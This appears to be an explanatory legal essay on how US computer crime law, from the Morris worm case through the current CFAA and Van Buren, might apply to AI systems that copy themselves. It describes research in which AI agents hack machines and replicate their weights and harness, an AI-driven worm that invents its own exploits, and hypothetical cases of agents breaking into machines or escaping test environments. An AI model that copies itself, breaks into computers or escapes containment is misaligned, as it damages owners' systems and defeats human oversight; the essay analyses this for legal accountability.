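# Computer crime law on self-propagating code, and whether it covers AI systems that copy themselves

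## Worms, the elements of a crime, and AI systems that copy themselves

Self-propagating code copies itself and spreads to other computers without a person starting each copy. In the best-known early example, a graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program in November 1988 that crashed machines at universities and military sites across the United States. American prosecutors charge the people responsible for such programs under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal computer crime statute. Many other countries have similar offences, often modelled on the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime. In practice, a prosecution under any of these laws starts with a person who started the program. AI systems can now also copy themselves to other machines, sometimes without being told to, and it is much less clear who, if anyone, has then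 committed a crime.

A worm is self-propagating code that travels over a network as a complete program, while a virus attaches itself to other files and spreads when those files do. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, made nearly the same distinction, although people at the time called Morris's program both a worm and a virus. It matters more for criminal law that a worm needs little human help to spread. The last human act involved may be its release, meaning the act that starts the code running on a network. After that, a single copy can infect thousands of machines within minutes, according to IEEE, the engineers' association.

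### What a prosecutor has to prove

Most crimes require a guilty act and a guilty mind. The Congressional Research Service's guide *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024) divides the guilty act into what the accused did or failed to do, the circumstances at the time and, for some crimes, a result. If a man sends a command to a company's server that he has no permission to use, and the server stops working, the command is the act, the missing permission is a circumstance and the server's failure is the result. The guide lists the CFAA's damage provision among the federal crimes that require a result, because the accused's actions must have damaged a computer. If no damage occurs, a prosecutor may still be able to charge an attempt.

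American lawyers often turn to the *Model Penal Code* for more precise definitions. The American Law Institute first produced this model statute in 1962 for the states to adapt. It is not itself binding law, but the Congressional Research Service cites a count of 34 state codes that it influenced. Under the Code, an act is a bodily movement, and it must be voluntary, as pressing Enter normally is. A reflex or a movement during sleep therefore cannot make anyone guilty. A failure to act counts only where the law imposes a duty to act, as federal law does on certain professionals who learn of child abuse. So an office worker who notices a worm on the company network and does nothing has ordinarily committed no crime.

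The accused must have had a guilty mind at the time of the act, according to *Artificial Guilt?*, a Just Security guide for practising lawyers. Someone who starts a program innocently and learns an hour later that it is attacking a hospital did not have a guilty mind when starting it. To secure a conviction for what happened afterwards, a prosecutor would need either a further act or a legal duty to switch the program off.

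If the crime requires a result, the prosecutor must also prove that the act caused it. The leading modern statement of this requirement is in the Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Burrage sold heroin to a man who died after taking it with several other drugs, and medical experts could not say whether the man would have lived without the heroin. The Court threw out the heavier sentence that depended on the death. It explained that the act must be the actual cause of the result, which ordinarily means that the result would not have happened without the act, and must also be the legal or "proximate" cause. The trial judge had refused to instruct the jury that the death had to be a direct result of the heroin or a reasonably probable consequence of it, but the Supreme Court did not decide the question of proximate cause.

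The first part is easy to show for an ordinary worm, because no machine would have caught it if nobody had released it. It is nearly as easy for an AI agent, an AI model connected to software tools that takes a series of actions toward a goal without step-by-step direction, because the agent would not have broken into anything if nobody had started it. The second part is harder to show for an agent, because the person's act led to the damage only through a choice of target and method that the person did not make and may have had no reason to expect.

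The remaining element is the mental state, or *mens rea*. Older criminal law had dozens of overlapping words for it ("maliciously", "wantonly", "feloniously"), which the *Model Penal Code* replaced with four ranked levels. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates these levels with a restaurant patron whose glass falls from a rooftop onto the people below. In a comparable computer case, a student writes a program that copies itself around a university laboratory's network, and the program spreads beyond the laboratory and crashes the university's mail server.

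- Intent, which the Code calls purpose, means that the result was her conscious object. She released the program in order to bring the mail server down.
- Knowledge means she was aware that the result was practically certain, even though she was after something else. She wanted free computing time on every machine she could reach, and she knew the mail server could not carry the load.
- Recklessness means that she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". She knew the laboratory's firewall was faulty and that the program might get through it, and she ran it anyway.
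- Negligence means that she should have been aware of such a risk and was not. It never occurred to her that the laboratory had an outside connection, though any careful programmer would have checked.

The damage is the same in each case. Recklessness and negligence both require a gross departure from how an ordinary careful person would behave, so a small slip is neither. The difference is whether the student saw the risk, which a prosecutor usually has to infer from messages, logs and earlier warnings.

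Under the Code, proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so proof that the student meant to crash the server is also enough for a crime that requires recklessness. Where a statute names no mental state, recklessness is enough but negligence is not. Federal law has no uniform definitions of these terms, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Federal courts sometimes borrow from the Code, but "intentionally" in a federal statute means whatever the courts have held it to mean there. For a small class of strict liability offences, mostly concerning things like explosives and toxic substances, the accused's state of mind is irrelevant.

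The law considers a person's mental state separately for each element of a crime, and a person can intend one element and cause another by accident. Morris intended to get into other people's computers but badly underestimated how fast his worm would multiply, so his appeal depended on whether the word "intentionally" in the statute applied only to the access or also to the harm that followed.

### What it takes to copy an AI system

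A conventional worm is one small package. An AI system has more parts, and a copy that lacks any of them does not run.

The largest part of an AI system is usually the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a model cannot read this file in normal use. It only takes in text and produces text. But an agent with command-line access to the file system could copy the weights exactly, like any other file, and start a new instance. At two bytes per number, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes, and one with 122 billion takes up about 244.

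The weights run with agent software, often called a harness, which passes information to the model, carries out the commands the model writes, and keeps a memory of what has happened so far. Without it, the model can describe how to log in to a server but cannot do it. The copy also needs a prompt, the text that sets its task. When Air, Volkov and colleagues tested replication in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the agent had to break into a machine, then set up a server there to run the model, with a copy of the harness and the prompt. The prompt may interest a criminal lawyer most, since it is the closest thing among these components to a record of what a person asked for.

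Finally, the copy needs a machine that can run it, which for a capable model means one with a powerful graphics processor (GPU). Most computers lack one. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) worked around this in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which describes an AI-driven worm they built inside a sealed virtual network. The worm copied the whole system to machines with a GPU. On weaker machines, including small internet-connected devices, it installed only the agent software, which sent its queries back to a captured GPU machine. Whether such a device holds a "copy of the AI" is debatable, since the model runs elsewhere, but the worm has still broken into the device.

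An AI system is harder to copy than a worm because it is larger and fewer machines can run it. The difference that matters in court, though, is who chooses the method of attack. Guan and colleagues contrast the "encoded logic" of older worms with the "generated logic" of AI-driven ones. The author of an older worm chose its break-in methods and wrote them into the code. An investigator can learn from the code what the author planned, and the worm stops once system owners have patched those particular flaws. An AI-driven worm works out its attack on each machine it reaches, and tries something else if that fails. The one that Guan and colleagues built read published security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model had finished training, so nobody could have put those attacks into the model beforehand. A person who releases such a worm may intend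 it to spread without knowing how it will do so, and a person who releases an ordinary AI agent may intend neither the spread nor the method.

### Five cases

AI-initiated replication means an AI system puts a working copy of itself on another computer when no person told it to. The examples below start with one that is not AI-initiated. In each, the developer is whoever built or trained the model, and the operator is whoever runs it or gives it tasks.

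In the first case, a person builds an AI-driven worm and releases it, intending it to spread. This is the Morris situation with a more capable program. The release is a voluntary act, and the spread was the person's conscious object. The accused would have a weak defense in arguing, even truthfully, that the worm selected its own victims and way in, because they built it to do that.

In the second case, a user gives an agent a lawful task, and the agent breaks into another machine and copies itself there. The user's only act was to type the request. The break-in is the user's crime only if the user knew it would happen or, for offences where recklessness is enough, saw a serious risk of it and went ahead anyway. The other possible defendant is the developer, who may never have heard of this user or this task.

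In Case 3, a model under test leaves the developer's test environment and copies itself to a stranger's machine. The developer ran the model, so there is no customer in between. The accused might be the company as well as its staff, since "person" in the *Model Penal Code* includes a corporation where relevant. Awareness of the risk could be easier to prove than in Case 2, since people generally build a sealed environment because they think something might get out. But the Code's test of recklessness also covers the nature and purpose of the conduct, and finding out whether a model is dangerous is a respectable purpose. Much would depend on how well the environment was sealed and what the staff already knew about the seal.

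In case 4, a copy that no one operates makes further copies. This is possible at least under test conditions, since the copies that Air and colleagues produced could go on to make more. By the third or fourth copy, no human act is close to the event. A prosecutor can trace the chain back to whoever started the first system, though legal causation becomes harder to establish with each copy, or can look for someone who knew about the copy and had a duty to stop it. Guan and colleagues' worm had no single point of control, so even such a person may not have been able to stop it.

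In Case 5, an AI copies itself to computing capacity rented through a valid account, without stealing a password or exploiting a flaw. The company that owns the machines has sold time on them, as it normally does. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, separates deviant behaviour by AI agents, which departs from what people expect of a system without necessarily breaking any rule, from the narrower class of behaviour that falls under criminal law. The copying in Case 5 may appall the developer and count as deviant, yet still not be a crime.

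Campedelli reports a classification by Hayward and Maas into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. Case 1 is plainly a crime with AI, and Cases 2 to 4 look like crimes by AI. That label describes Cases 2 to 4 fairly, but a prosecution also needs a defendant, and the label doesn't identify one. Just Security warns of an accountability gap, in which an AI system harms victims and there is no obvious person to punish.

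The statutes assume that a person intended the act, but this assumption fits each case from 1 to 4 less well than the one before. The person who wrote the worm in Case 1 meant it to spread. The user in Case 2 meant something else, the developer in Case 3 may have been trying to prevent what happened, and in Case 4 nobody was running the copy. It is therefore less clear in each case how much of the offence a prosecutor could prove. In Case 5, even a confession might not be enough, because there may have been no unauthorized entry.

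## The Morris worm and the intent the court required

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell when he began writing his worm in October 1988. He had an account on the department's computers and had been discussing with other graduate students how secure networks were and whether he could get past their defenses. According to the Second Circuit, he wanted to show that network security was inadequate by exploiting defects he had found. He meant the worm to spread widely while using so little computing time that nobody would notice it.

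The worm had four ways into a computer. It exploited programming errors in a common mail program and in "finger", a program for looking up basic information about another computer's users. It also used a feature that let certain users of one machine onto another without a password, and it guessed passwords.

Morris also tried to limit the copying, because several copies on one machine would slow it down and eventually crash it. The worm checked each computer for an existing copy and normally did not install itself if it found one. But Morris worried that other programmers would protect their machines by programming them to falsely report a copy, so he had the worm install itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine, so copies still accumulated. He had also counted on routine shutdowns to kill the worm, but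 these typically came only every week or two.

Morris released the worm on November 2 from a computer at MIT, to hide its connection with Cornell. He soon saw that it was spreading much faster than he had planned and contacted a friend at Harvard. The two sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and prevent reinfection, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. An Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times (1990) put the number of immobilized computers at about 6,000. The estimated cost of dealing with the worm ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. Morris's lawyer, Thomas Guidoboni, disputed the prosecution's figures, saying at a forum a few years later that an ordinary civil court would have dismissed them as "speculative" (*Electronic Vandalism*, National Academies Press).

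### The 1986 offence

Prosecutors charged Morris under a provision that Congress had added to the CFAA in 1986. To convict him, they had to prove that he

- "intentionally accesse[d] a Federal interest computer without authorization";
- by doing so altered, damaged or destroyed information in such a computer, or prevented its authorized use; and
- thereby caused losses of $1,000 or more within a year.

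The phrase "Federal interest computer" limited the offence to matters of national concern, such as attacks on federal government computers or those of certain financial institutions, and attacks across state lines. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), explained two drafting choices that happen to suit worms. Prosecutors could add together the losses that one act caused to different victims, so five sites losing $200 each would reach the threshold. The damaged computer also did not have to be the one the offender had signed on to.

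A jury convicted Morris in January 1990. The Associated Press reported that the prosecution asked for the maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. In May, Judge Howard Munson sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision. Morris appealed on the questions of his intent and his permission to use the network.

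### Did he have to intend the damage?

Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. The government would then have had to prove that he meant to stop other people from using their computers, which would have been difficult because he had tried to limit the copying and warn people. The government replied that the comma after "authorization" separated the access from the damage, so "intentionally" applied only to the access.

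The judges did not think a comma could settle the question, because courts had applied mental-state words in other statutes to later phrases regardless of punctuation, as the Supreme Court did with a food stamp law in *Liparota v. United States* (1985). The Second Circuit therefore looked at how Congress had drafted the offence.

The 1984 version applied to a person who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorization and by that means "knowingly" used, modified or destroyed information in it. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" and used the new word only once, before "accesses".

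The Senate Judiciary Committee had preferred "intentionally", a stricter standard than "knowingly", because it was concerned about people who "stumble into" someone else's files, for instance by signing on to a computer they are allowed to use and opening the wrong file. Under a "knowingly" standard, a jury might decide that such a person had been practically certain that the mistake could happen. The committee wanted to prosecute only people who clearly intended to enter without permission. The Second Circuit inferred that Congress had chosen "intentionally" with entry in mind, and that the word should apply only to entry.

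Parts of the legislative record also supported Morris. The same Senate report described the new offence as aimed at those who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" other people's data, and the House committee called it a "malicious damage" felony. Morris also argued that some other offences in the Act stated a mental state twice because each part required a different one. The offence on national security information, for example, required knowing access and then a separate intent, or reason to believe, that the information would be used against the United States. Where one standard covered both parts, he said, Congress needed to state it only once. The court called this explanation plausible but noted that the 1984 version of his own offence had used the same word twice, and that Congress had dropped the second one. It dismissed the passages that supported him as "isolated language" and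 held that the offence required only that he intend the access.

The dropped word is the court's best argument. Its use of the passages about stumbling into files is weaker, since a committee could want a strict standard for entry and still expect prosecutors to prove the accused's state of mind about the damage. The court's word "isolated" is also hard to justify, because the descriptions of the offence's purpose came from committees of both houses. Still, the Ninth Circuit rejected the same argument about a later version of the offence in *United States v. Sablan* (1996), as the law professor Orin Kerr notes in *Cybercrime's Scope* (2003).

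The Second Circuit required prosecutors to prove that Morris intentionally entered computers without authorization and that this entry caused the damage and the loss. Morris had argued that they also had to prove he intended the damage, but the court did not require intent, recklessness or negligence about it. His miscalculation was therefore no defense, and a more careful programmer whose worm caused the same damage would have been just as guilty.

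### Treating an accident like sabotage

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, objected that the law, as the courts now read it, did not distinguish between Morris and a "computer terrorist" who set out to cause damage. In mid-1991 EFF announced that it would urge the Supreme Court to hear the case, but made clear that it was not defending what Morris had done.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October. In an editorial for EFF (1991), its lawyer Mike Godwin wrote that Morris's conduct should be punishable, but not as a felony, and supported Senate amendments that would have made it a misdemeanor. At the later forum, he said criminal law is for punishing people "for setting out to do bad things, not for unwittingly doing bad things".

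That principle doesn't quite fit Morris, who had set out to break into other people's computers. The Second Circuit described the felony as an aggravated form of trespass. Intentionally entering a government computer without permission was already a misdemeanor, and the felony applied to trespassers who also caused damage or loss above the threshold. On this view, Morris was punished for a deliberate wrong, and the accidental harm only made it more serious. The better criticism is that very little harm was enough to make it a felony. Godwin quoted Marc Rotenberg of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, who called the $1,000 threshold "extraordinarily low" for a felony.

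Mark Rasch, one of the government's lawyers in the case, replied to Godwin at the forum that a judge can distinguish accidents from sabotage in sentencing, even if the definition of the offence makes no such distinction. He said Morris had stayed out of prison because the damage was accidental.

Lawrence Kestenbaum, a lawyer and fellow Cornell student who watched the sentencing, gave a more complicated account in Computer Underground Digest's *Observation of Robert Morris Sentencing* (1990). The report prepared for the judge had applied the federal sentencing guideline for fraud and deceit, added points for special skills, and arrived at what Kestenbaum remembered as about 21 months. Guidoboni argued that destruction of property, which carried a lower sentence, was a closer match. Munson decided that none of the guidelines applied or was even analogous, which left him free to choose the sentence.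 Kestenbaum does not report him saying anything about an accident. Rasch may have been right about the judge's motive, but Morris, who still had a felony conviction, avoided prison because his crime was too new for the guidelines, and later defendants could not rely on that.

A columnist named Dorn defended the conviction by asserting that an intrusion by definition shows an intent to do harm, a view he attributed to the Supreme Court. In a letter for EFF, Godwin pointed out that the Supreme Court had not heard the case and that the lower courts had not said this either. If every intrusion showed an intent to harm, the appeal would have been pointless. The Second Circuit treated the intent to enter and the intent to harm as separate, and it upheld the conviction because the statute required only the intent to enter.

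### Accounts on some of the machines

The second question was whether Morris had acted "without authorization". The offence did not cover a person who merely "exceeds authorized access", such as an employee who reads off-limits files on a work computer. Morris had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, which were all on the Internet, and this allowed him to send mail to other machines on the network and look up their users. He argued that he had at most exceeded his authorized access, and relied on the Senate committee's remark that the offence was aimed at "outsiders". According to *Electronic Vandalism*, Guidoboni had gone further and claimed that Morris, as a member of the Internet community, had authorized access to every computer on it.

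The court held that permission to use one computer is not permission to use the rest. It cited an example from the Senate report, in which a Labor Department employee uses the department's machines to get into an FBI computer and is guilty despite having a legitimate account at Labor. Morris also weakened his own case by conceding that he was guilty of the misdemeanor of trespassing on government computers, which likewise required access without authorization.

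Morris was allowed to use the mail and finger programs, but the court held that a jury could treat the way he used them as access without authorization. He had not used them "in any way related to their intended function". Instead of sending mail or looking up people's details, he used holes in the two programs to get into other computers.

Kerr traces this "intended function" test to the social norms of computer users. Someone who runs a mail service on a network implicitly invites others to send mail through it, but users don't understand that to include exploiting its bugs. He adds that the test seems objective, since it depends on the function stated in a program and its documentation, not on what its designers privately intended.

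The court also had simpler evidence of unauthorized access, because the worm guessed strangers' passwords, which is hard to call authorized under any test. It quoted the trial judge, who accepted that Morris may only have exceeded his authority when he first inserted the worm, but noted that he had designed it to spread to computers where he had no account and no permission to release it. The clearest unauthorized access therefore took place on machines that the worm reached by itself, after Morris had released it.

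The court declined to define "authorization", calling it a word of common usage without any technical or ambiguous meaning. Kerr disagrees, and much of his article is about how differently courts have understood the word. *It's Virus Season Again, Has Your Computer Been Vaccinated*, a 1994 note in the *Washington University Law Quarterly*, called this part of the opinion "very fact-specific" and of limited value as precedent. That seems right for borderline uses of a service, but the limitation matters less for a program that breaks in through a software flaw, which is what the court considered.

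### Whose access was it?

Morris released the worm once, from one computer, and it entered thousands of others. Kerr asks whether that was a single access by Morris or a new access each time the worm copied itself. The court did not have to decide, because Morris accepted the government's theory that he had caused the worm to access many computers and disputed only whether he had permission.

Morris may have given up a good argument, that he did not himself access the computers his worm infected. In the words of the 1994 note, someone who writes such a program "does not personally access each computer that is infected", and has arguably accessed only the one where it started. For Morris that was the computer at MIT, where the trial judge thought he might merely have exceeded his authority. If the court had counted only that as his access, the charge could have failed. The obvious answer is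 that a person who builds a program to enter other people's computers is using it to enter them. *Morris* is consistent with that answer, but the court did not have to defend it because nobody argued against it.

The court also did not ask whether Morris needed to have particular computers in mind. He did not pick the individual machines, and the worm spread at a speed he had not chosen or expected. But he intended it to enter other people's computers, and that general intention was enough to convict him.

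This helps the prosecutor in Case 1, where a person releases an AI-driven worm meaning it to spread. The accused may never have heard of the hospital it reached or the flaw it used to get in, and may have hoped that it would do no harm. As the Second Circuit read the 1986 offence, the prosecutor would not have to prove otherwise. The worm can invent its own attacks, which goes beyond the facts of *Morris*, where Morris had written all four methods into the code. But his conviction depended on his intention to get into other people's machines without permission, and the person in Case 1 has the same intention.

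The same reasoning fails in Case 3, where a model under test leaves the developer's environment and copies itself to a stranger's machine. The lack of permission might be easy to prove, because a model that gets in through a software flaw is not using the software for its intended function. Under *Morris*, the prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended the damage, even if it were enormous. But the prosecutor would still have to find a person who intended the entry, and in Case 3 there isn't one.

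The Senate committee wrote that intent requires more than a voluntary act or having caused a result. The act or the result must have been the person's "conscious objective". The developer's staff would therefore not have committed the 1986 offence by deliberately starting the test unless they wanted the model to enter someone else's computer. Being practically certain that it would get out would not be enough, because the committee chose intent as the standard instead of "knowingly".

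A prosecutor might still argue, as Rasch did at the forum, that the law presumes people intend the natural and probable consequences of their actions. But the committee had chosen "intentionally" partly because it feared that juries would reason in much the same way, holding people responsible for an entry they did not intend because they had acted deliberately at the keyboard. The developer in Case 3 could also point to the sealed test environment as evidence that its staff wanted the model to stay inside.

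## The present Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, clause by clause

The 1986 offence in the *Morris* case required unauthorized access, so a person who had permission to use a computer might commit no federal crime by uploading a virus to it. At the forum published by National Academies Press, lawyers discussed a hypothetical in which a man called Joe posts a program containing a virus on a computer club's public bulletin board. Other people download the program, and the virus does considerable damage. Scott Charney, who headed the Justice Department's computer crime unit, was not sure there was a criminal case, because the board was open to everyone, including Joe. Mark Rasch thought Joe would escape liability even if he had meant to destroy all the information on the machine. He blamed the legislators' analogy to an office break-in, in which the intruder is guilty of trespass whatever he does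 inside.

Charney said the department had asked Congress to punish anyone who uploads a virus intending to damage other people's material, whether or not they are allowed on the system. Rasch also saw some merit in punishing recklessness because it would encourage users to be careful, but he said prosecutors would still have to prove what the accused had been thinking.

### The reckless transmission offence of 1994

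In September 1994, Congress replaced the 1986 offence with two new ones. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on *The National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1995* (1996) reprints both in full. Each applied to a person who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" to a computer, and neither required unauthorized access. Instead, the prosecutor had to show that the owner of the receiving computer had not authorized the harmful part of the program. That part also had to cause at least $1,000 of loss or damage within a year, or affect someone's medical care.

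The two offences differed in mental state. If the sender intended to damage a system or deny people the use of it, the maximum sentence was five years in prison. If the sender acted with "reckless disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of those results, the maximum was one year. The law review survey *Computer related crimes* suggested that this new misdemeanor might make it easier to prosecute people who spread viruses recklessly, without intending harm.

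The offence lasted about two years, until Congress rewrote the provision again in October 1996. The new text punished reckless damage only if the person had intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. A person who sent out harmful code without trespassing was now guilty only if they intended the damage.

The Senate Judiciary Committee explained that insiders should be liable only for damage they intended, while outsiders who break in should be liable for any damage, even accidental. "It is the intentional act of trespass that makes the conduct criminal," it wrote. Otherwise, hackers could break in knowing that accidental damage was no crime. This is a good reason to make trespassers liable for accidents again, as they had been under *Morris*. But it does not explain why Congress stopped punishing people who recklessly release harmful code from their own machines, whom the committee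 did not discuss separately.

The change matters in Case 2, where a user gives an agent a lawful task and it breaks into another machine. Suppose the user watched the agent break into one company's server last week and now asks it to collect prices from a supplier's website. The user wants the prices and hopes nothing will go wrong. Under the 1994 text, a prosecutor could argue that the user knowingly caused the agent to send commands to the supplier's computer and disregarded a serious risk of damage. Under the 1996 text, the user has probably committed no damage offence, because they intended neither the damage nor the unauthorized access.

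The 1994 offence would have been less useful in Case 3, where a model escapes from its developer's test environment. The staff knowingly sent commands to their own computers, but they were entitled to do that. A prosecutor would also have had to show that they knowingly caused a transmission to the stranger's machine, and they had sealed the environment to prevent one. The charge would have been stronger against a developer who knowingly gave a dangerous model an open internet connection, though a first offender would still have faced only a misdemeanor.

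### How the harm threshold moved

The 1996 Act created the three damage offences that are still in force, but it put the harm threshold inside the definition of "damage". Impairing a computer counted as damage only if it caused at least $5,000 of loss, affected medical care, injured someone or threatened public health or safety. In 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act made any impairment "damage" and moved the list of harms into the offence itself. It also added to that list damage to government computers used for justice, defense or national security.

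The Identity Theft Enforcement and Restitution Act of 2008 moved the list of harms again. Prosecutors no longer have to prove one of these harms to convict, but they still need one for a felony conviction on a first offence. According to the Department of Justice's manual for federal prosecutors, *Prosecuting Computer Crimes* (2015), the earlier rule had let people escape conviction if they damaged a computer without causing any of the listed harms. The 2008 Act also added damage to ten or more computers within a year to the list. Prosecutors can use this against someone who puts spyware on many machines when the cost to each owner is hard to measure.

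### The three damage offences today

Section 1030(a)(5) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18* now contains the following offences.

| | Clause (A) | Clause (B) | Clause (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Accessing a protected computer without authorization | Accessing a protected computer without authorization |
| Mental state for the act | Knowledge | Intent | Intent |
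| Required result | Unauthorized damage to a protected computer | Damage | Damage and loss |
| Mental state for the result | Intent | Recklessness | None |
| Harm threshold | None for a misdemeanor; one of six listed harms for a felony | None for a misdemeanor; one of six listed harms for a felony | No minimum amount of damage or loss |
| Maximum prison term, first conviction | 10 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 year | 5 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 year | 1 year |
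| Maximum after an earlier CFAA conviction | 20 years | 20 years | 10 years |

The six harms are:

- at least $5,000 of loss within a year;
- an actual or potential effect on someone's medical care;
- physical injury;
- a threat to public health or safety;
- damage to a computer used by or for the federal government for justice, defense or national security; and
- damage to ten or more protected computers within a year.

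The maximum sentence under clause (A) rises if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious injury or death, or attempts to. It is 20 years in prison for serious injury and life for death.

A worm can easily meet the felony threshold. Damage to ten computers is enough, and so is a total loss of $5,000, which the Department of Justice notes a single worm could cause by costing each of 5,000 computer owners one dollar. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the accused intended or foresaw the listed harm. The statute does not expressly require proximate cause either, but the department's manual for prosecutors recommends proving it where possible. In *United States v. Middleton* (2000), the Ninth Circuit approved an instruction that the loss had to be a "natural and foreseeable result" of the damage. Meeting that standard could be seriously difficult if an AI system caused the harm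 in an unusual way.

Clause (A) closes the gap the lawyers saw in Joe's case, because "without authorization" now applies to the damage. Joe's permission to use the bulletin board would not protect him if he meant the virus to harm other people's machines. Releasing a worm is normally a transmission, according to the manual, though cutting off a computer's electricity by hand probably is not. The harmful code can reach the victim indirectly and do its damage later. In *United States v. Sullivan* (2002), a man put malicious code into a program he wrote for his employer's network. The code lay dormant for four months, then downloaded other code that disabled several hundred employees' handheld computers. The Fourth Circuit held that he had knowingly caused a transmission.

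Clauses (B) and (C) apply only to people who access a computer without authorization. Under the 1986 Act, Morris's crime was a felony whether or not he had foreseen the damage. Today it would be a misdemeanor under clause (C) if the crashes were an accident, and a felony under clause (B) if he had been reckless about them. His decision to let the worm reinstall itself would be some evidence of recklessness.

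### Protected computers, damage and loss

The term "protected computer" includes computers used by the federal government or a financial institution, some voting systems, and any computer "used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication". A computer does not need security features to qualify. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2020) explains that courts have read the phrase about commerce and communication to include anything connected to the internet. The small devices that Guan and colleagues' worm broke into would therefore qualify. Since 2001 the definition has also included computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communication.

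Matwyshyn and Pell (2019) argue in *Broken* that the Act's enormous reach makes its vagueness more troubling. The Act does not define "without authorization", so a person may have to guess whether they have permission to use almost any computer in the world.

"Damage" means "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. The Department of Justice gives as examples deleting files, flooding a website until nobody can reach it, and installing a program that secretly records what someone types. An AI system that installs itself on a stranger's machine and takes over its processor would probably cause damage too. If so, the person in Case 1, who releases an AI-driven worm meaning it to spread, may also intend damage under clause (A), even if they hope every infected machine will keep working.

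The law is harder to apply to an intruder who views files without changing anything. The manual describes a community college that spends about $7,500 checking its systems after someone views a database of students' addresses and social security numbers. The staff find no malicious code or altered records. The college has suffered a loss, but it is doubtful whether its computers have suffered damage. A few civil courts have held that copying private data can impair its integrity, but the department urges caution because no criminal court had adopted this theory when the manual was written.

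"Loss" means the victim's reasonable costs, including investigation, repairs and revenue lost while a service is down. It includes the wages of employees who restore deleted files, but not the cost of helping the police investigate or of new security equipment unrelated to preventing further damage from the same offender.

### Attempts and conspiracies

Section 1030(b) punishes attempts and, since 2008, conspiracies. For a felony attempt, the prosecutor must show that the completed offence would have caused one of the listed harms. If investigators catch a worm's author just before the release, the ten-computer rule can apply even though the worm has not infected any computers.

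A conspiracy charge under § 1030(b) does not require an overt act, meaning a step toward carrying out the plan. The Department of Justice nevertheless recommends using the general federal conspiracy statute because the CFAA's penalties for conspiracy are unclear. The sentencing provisions repeatedly mention attempts but do not mention conspiracies separately.

Charging attempt or conspiracy doesn't solve the problem in Cases 2 and 3, because attempt requires trying to commit a crime and conspiracy requires agreeing to commit one. The user in Case 2 was trying to get lawful work done, and the developer's staff in Case 3 had agreed to run a test.

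### *Van Buren* and the closed gate

Clauses (B) and (C) depend on access "without authorization", and the Supreme Court's most important guidance on that phrase comes from the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia. Van Buren agreed to look up a licence plate in a police database for about $5,000, offered by a man who was working with the FBI. He had a valid login, but his department allowed him to use the database only for police work. A jury convicted him under § 1030(a)(2), which covers obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access, and the trial judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

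The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Barrett's opinion in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) held that people exceed their authorized access only if they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, and not merely by looking at permitted information for a bad reason. The opinion treated both kinds of unauthorized access as a "gates-up-or-down" question of whether a person may enter the computer or a given area of it. Outside hackers have no permission to enter the computer, while inside hackers may enter it but go into a closed area. Barrett pointed out that the government's reading could make an employee a criminal for reading the news on a work computer.

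This helps the accused in Case 5, where an AI system copies itself to computing capacity rented through a valid account. The gate is up, even if the hosting company would strongly object to what the customer's machine is running. The company's terms of service might forbid self-copying software, but the Court did not settle whether a contract can close a gate. A Lawfare commentary said the opinion should have been clearer about what counts as a gate, and the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* found that uncertainty remained about both terms of service and letters ordering a user to stay away.

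*Van Buren* has less effect on clause (A), which does not require access. An employee with full permission to use a company's network can still commit that offence by sending a program intended to damage it.

### What the accused has to know

The statute is also unclear about how much a person must know about the missing permission. Thaw (2013), in *Criminalizing Hacking, not Dating*, criticized the present wording because a person can meet the intent requirement by intending an act that happens to be unauthorized, without intending the access to be unauthorized. That would be far from what the Senate committee meant when it chose "intentionally" in 1986.

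Federal prosecutors follow a stricter rule under the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, last updated in May 2022. They will not charge access without authorization unless they are ready to prove that the defendant knew, "at the time of the defendant's conduct", the facts that made the access unauthorized. A password barrier, even one that failed to keep the defendant out, may help prove this knowledge, as may a clear written warning or the defendant's own messages.

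The policy also resolves, for federal prosecutors, some questions that *Van Buren* left open. They will not treat a breach of contract alone as ending a user's authorization, but they will treat it as ended once the user has received and understood an express withdrawal of permission. In Case 5, the hosting company could therefore strengthen a later prosecution by telling the customer in writing to stop using its machines. The prosecutor would still need evidence that the customer knowingly continued to use them.

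Under the policy, prosecutors should decline a case where the accused intended, and carried out, good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The developer in Case 3 probably falls outside this definition, because a developer studying its own model is not ordinarily accessing a stranger's computer for that purpose. A better defense is the knowledge requirement, because the developer's staff may not have known that the model had reached the stranger's machine.

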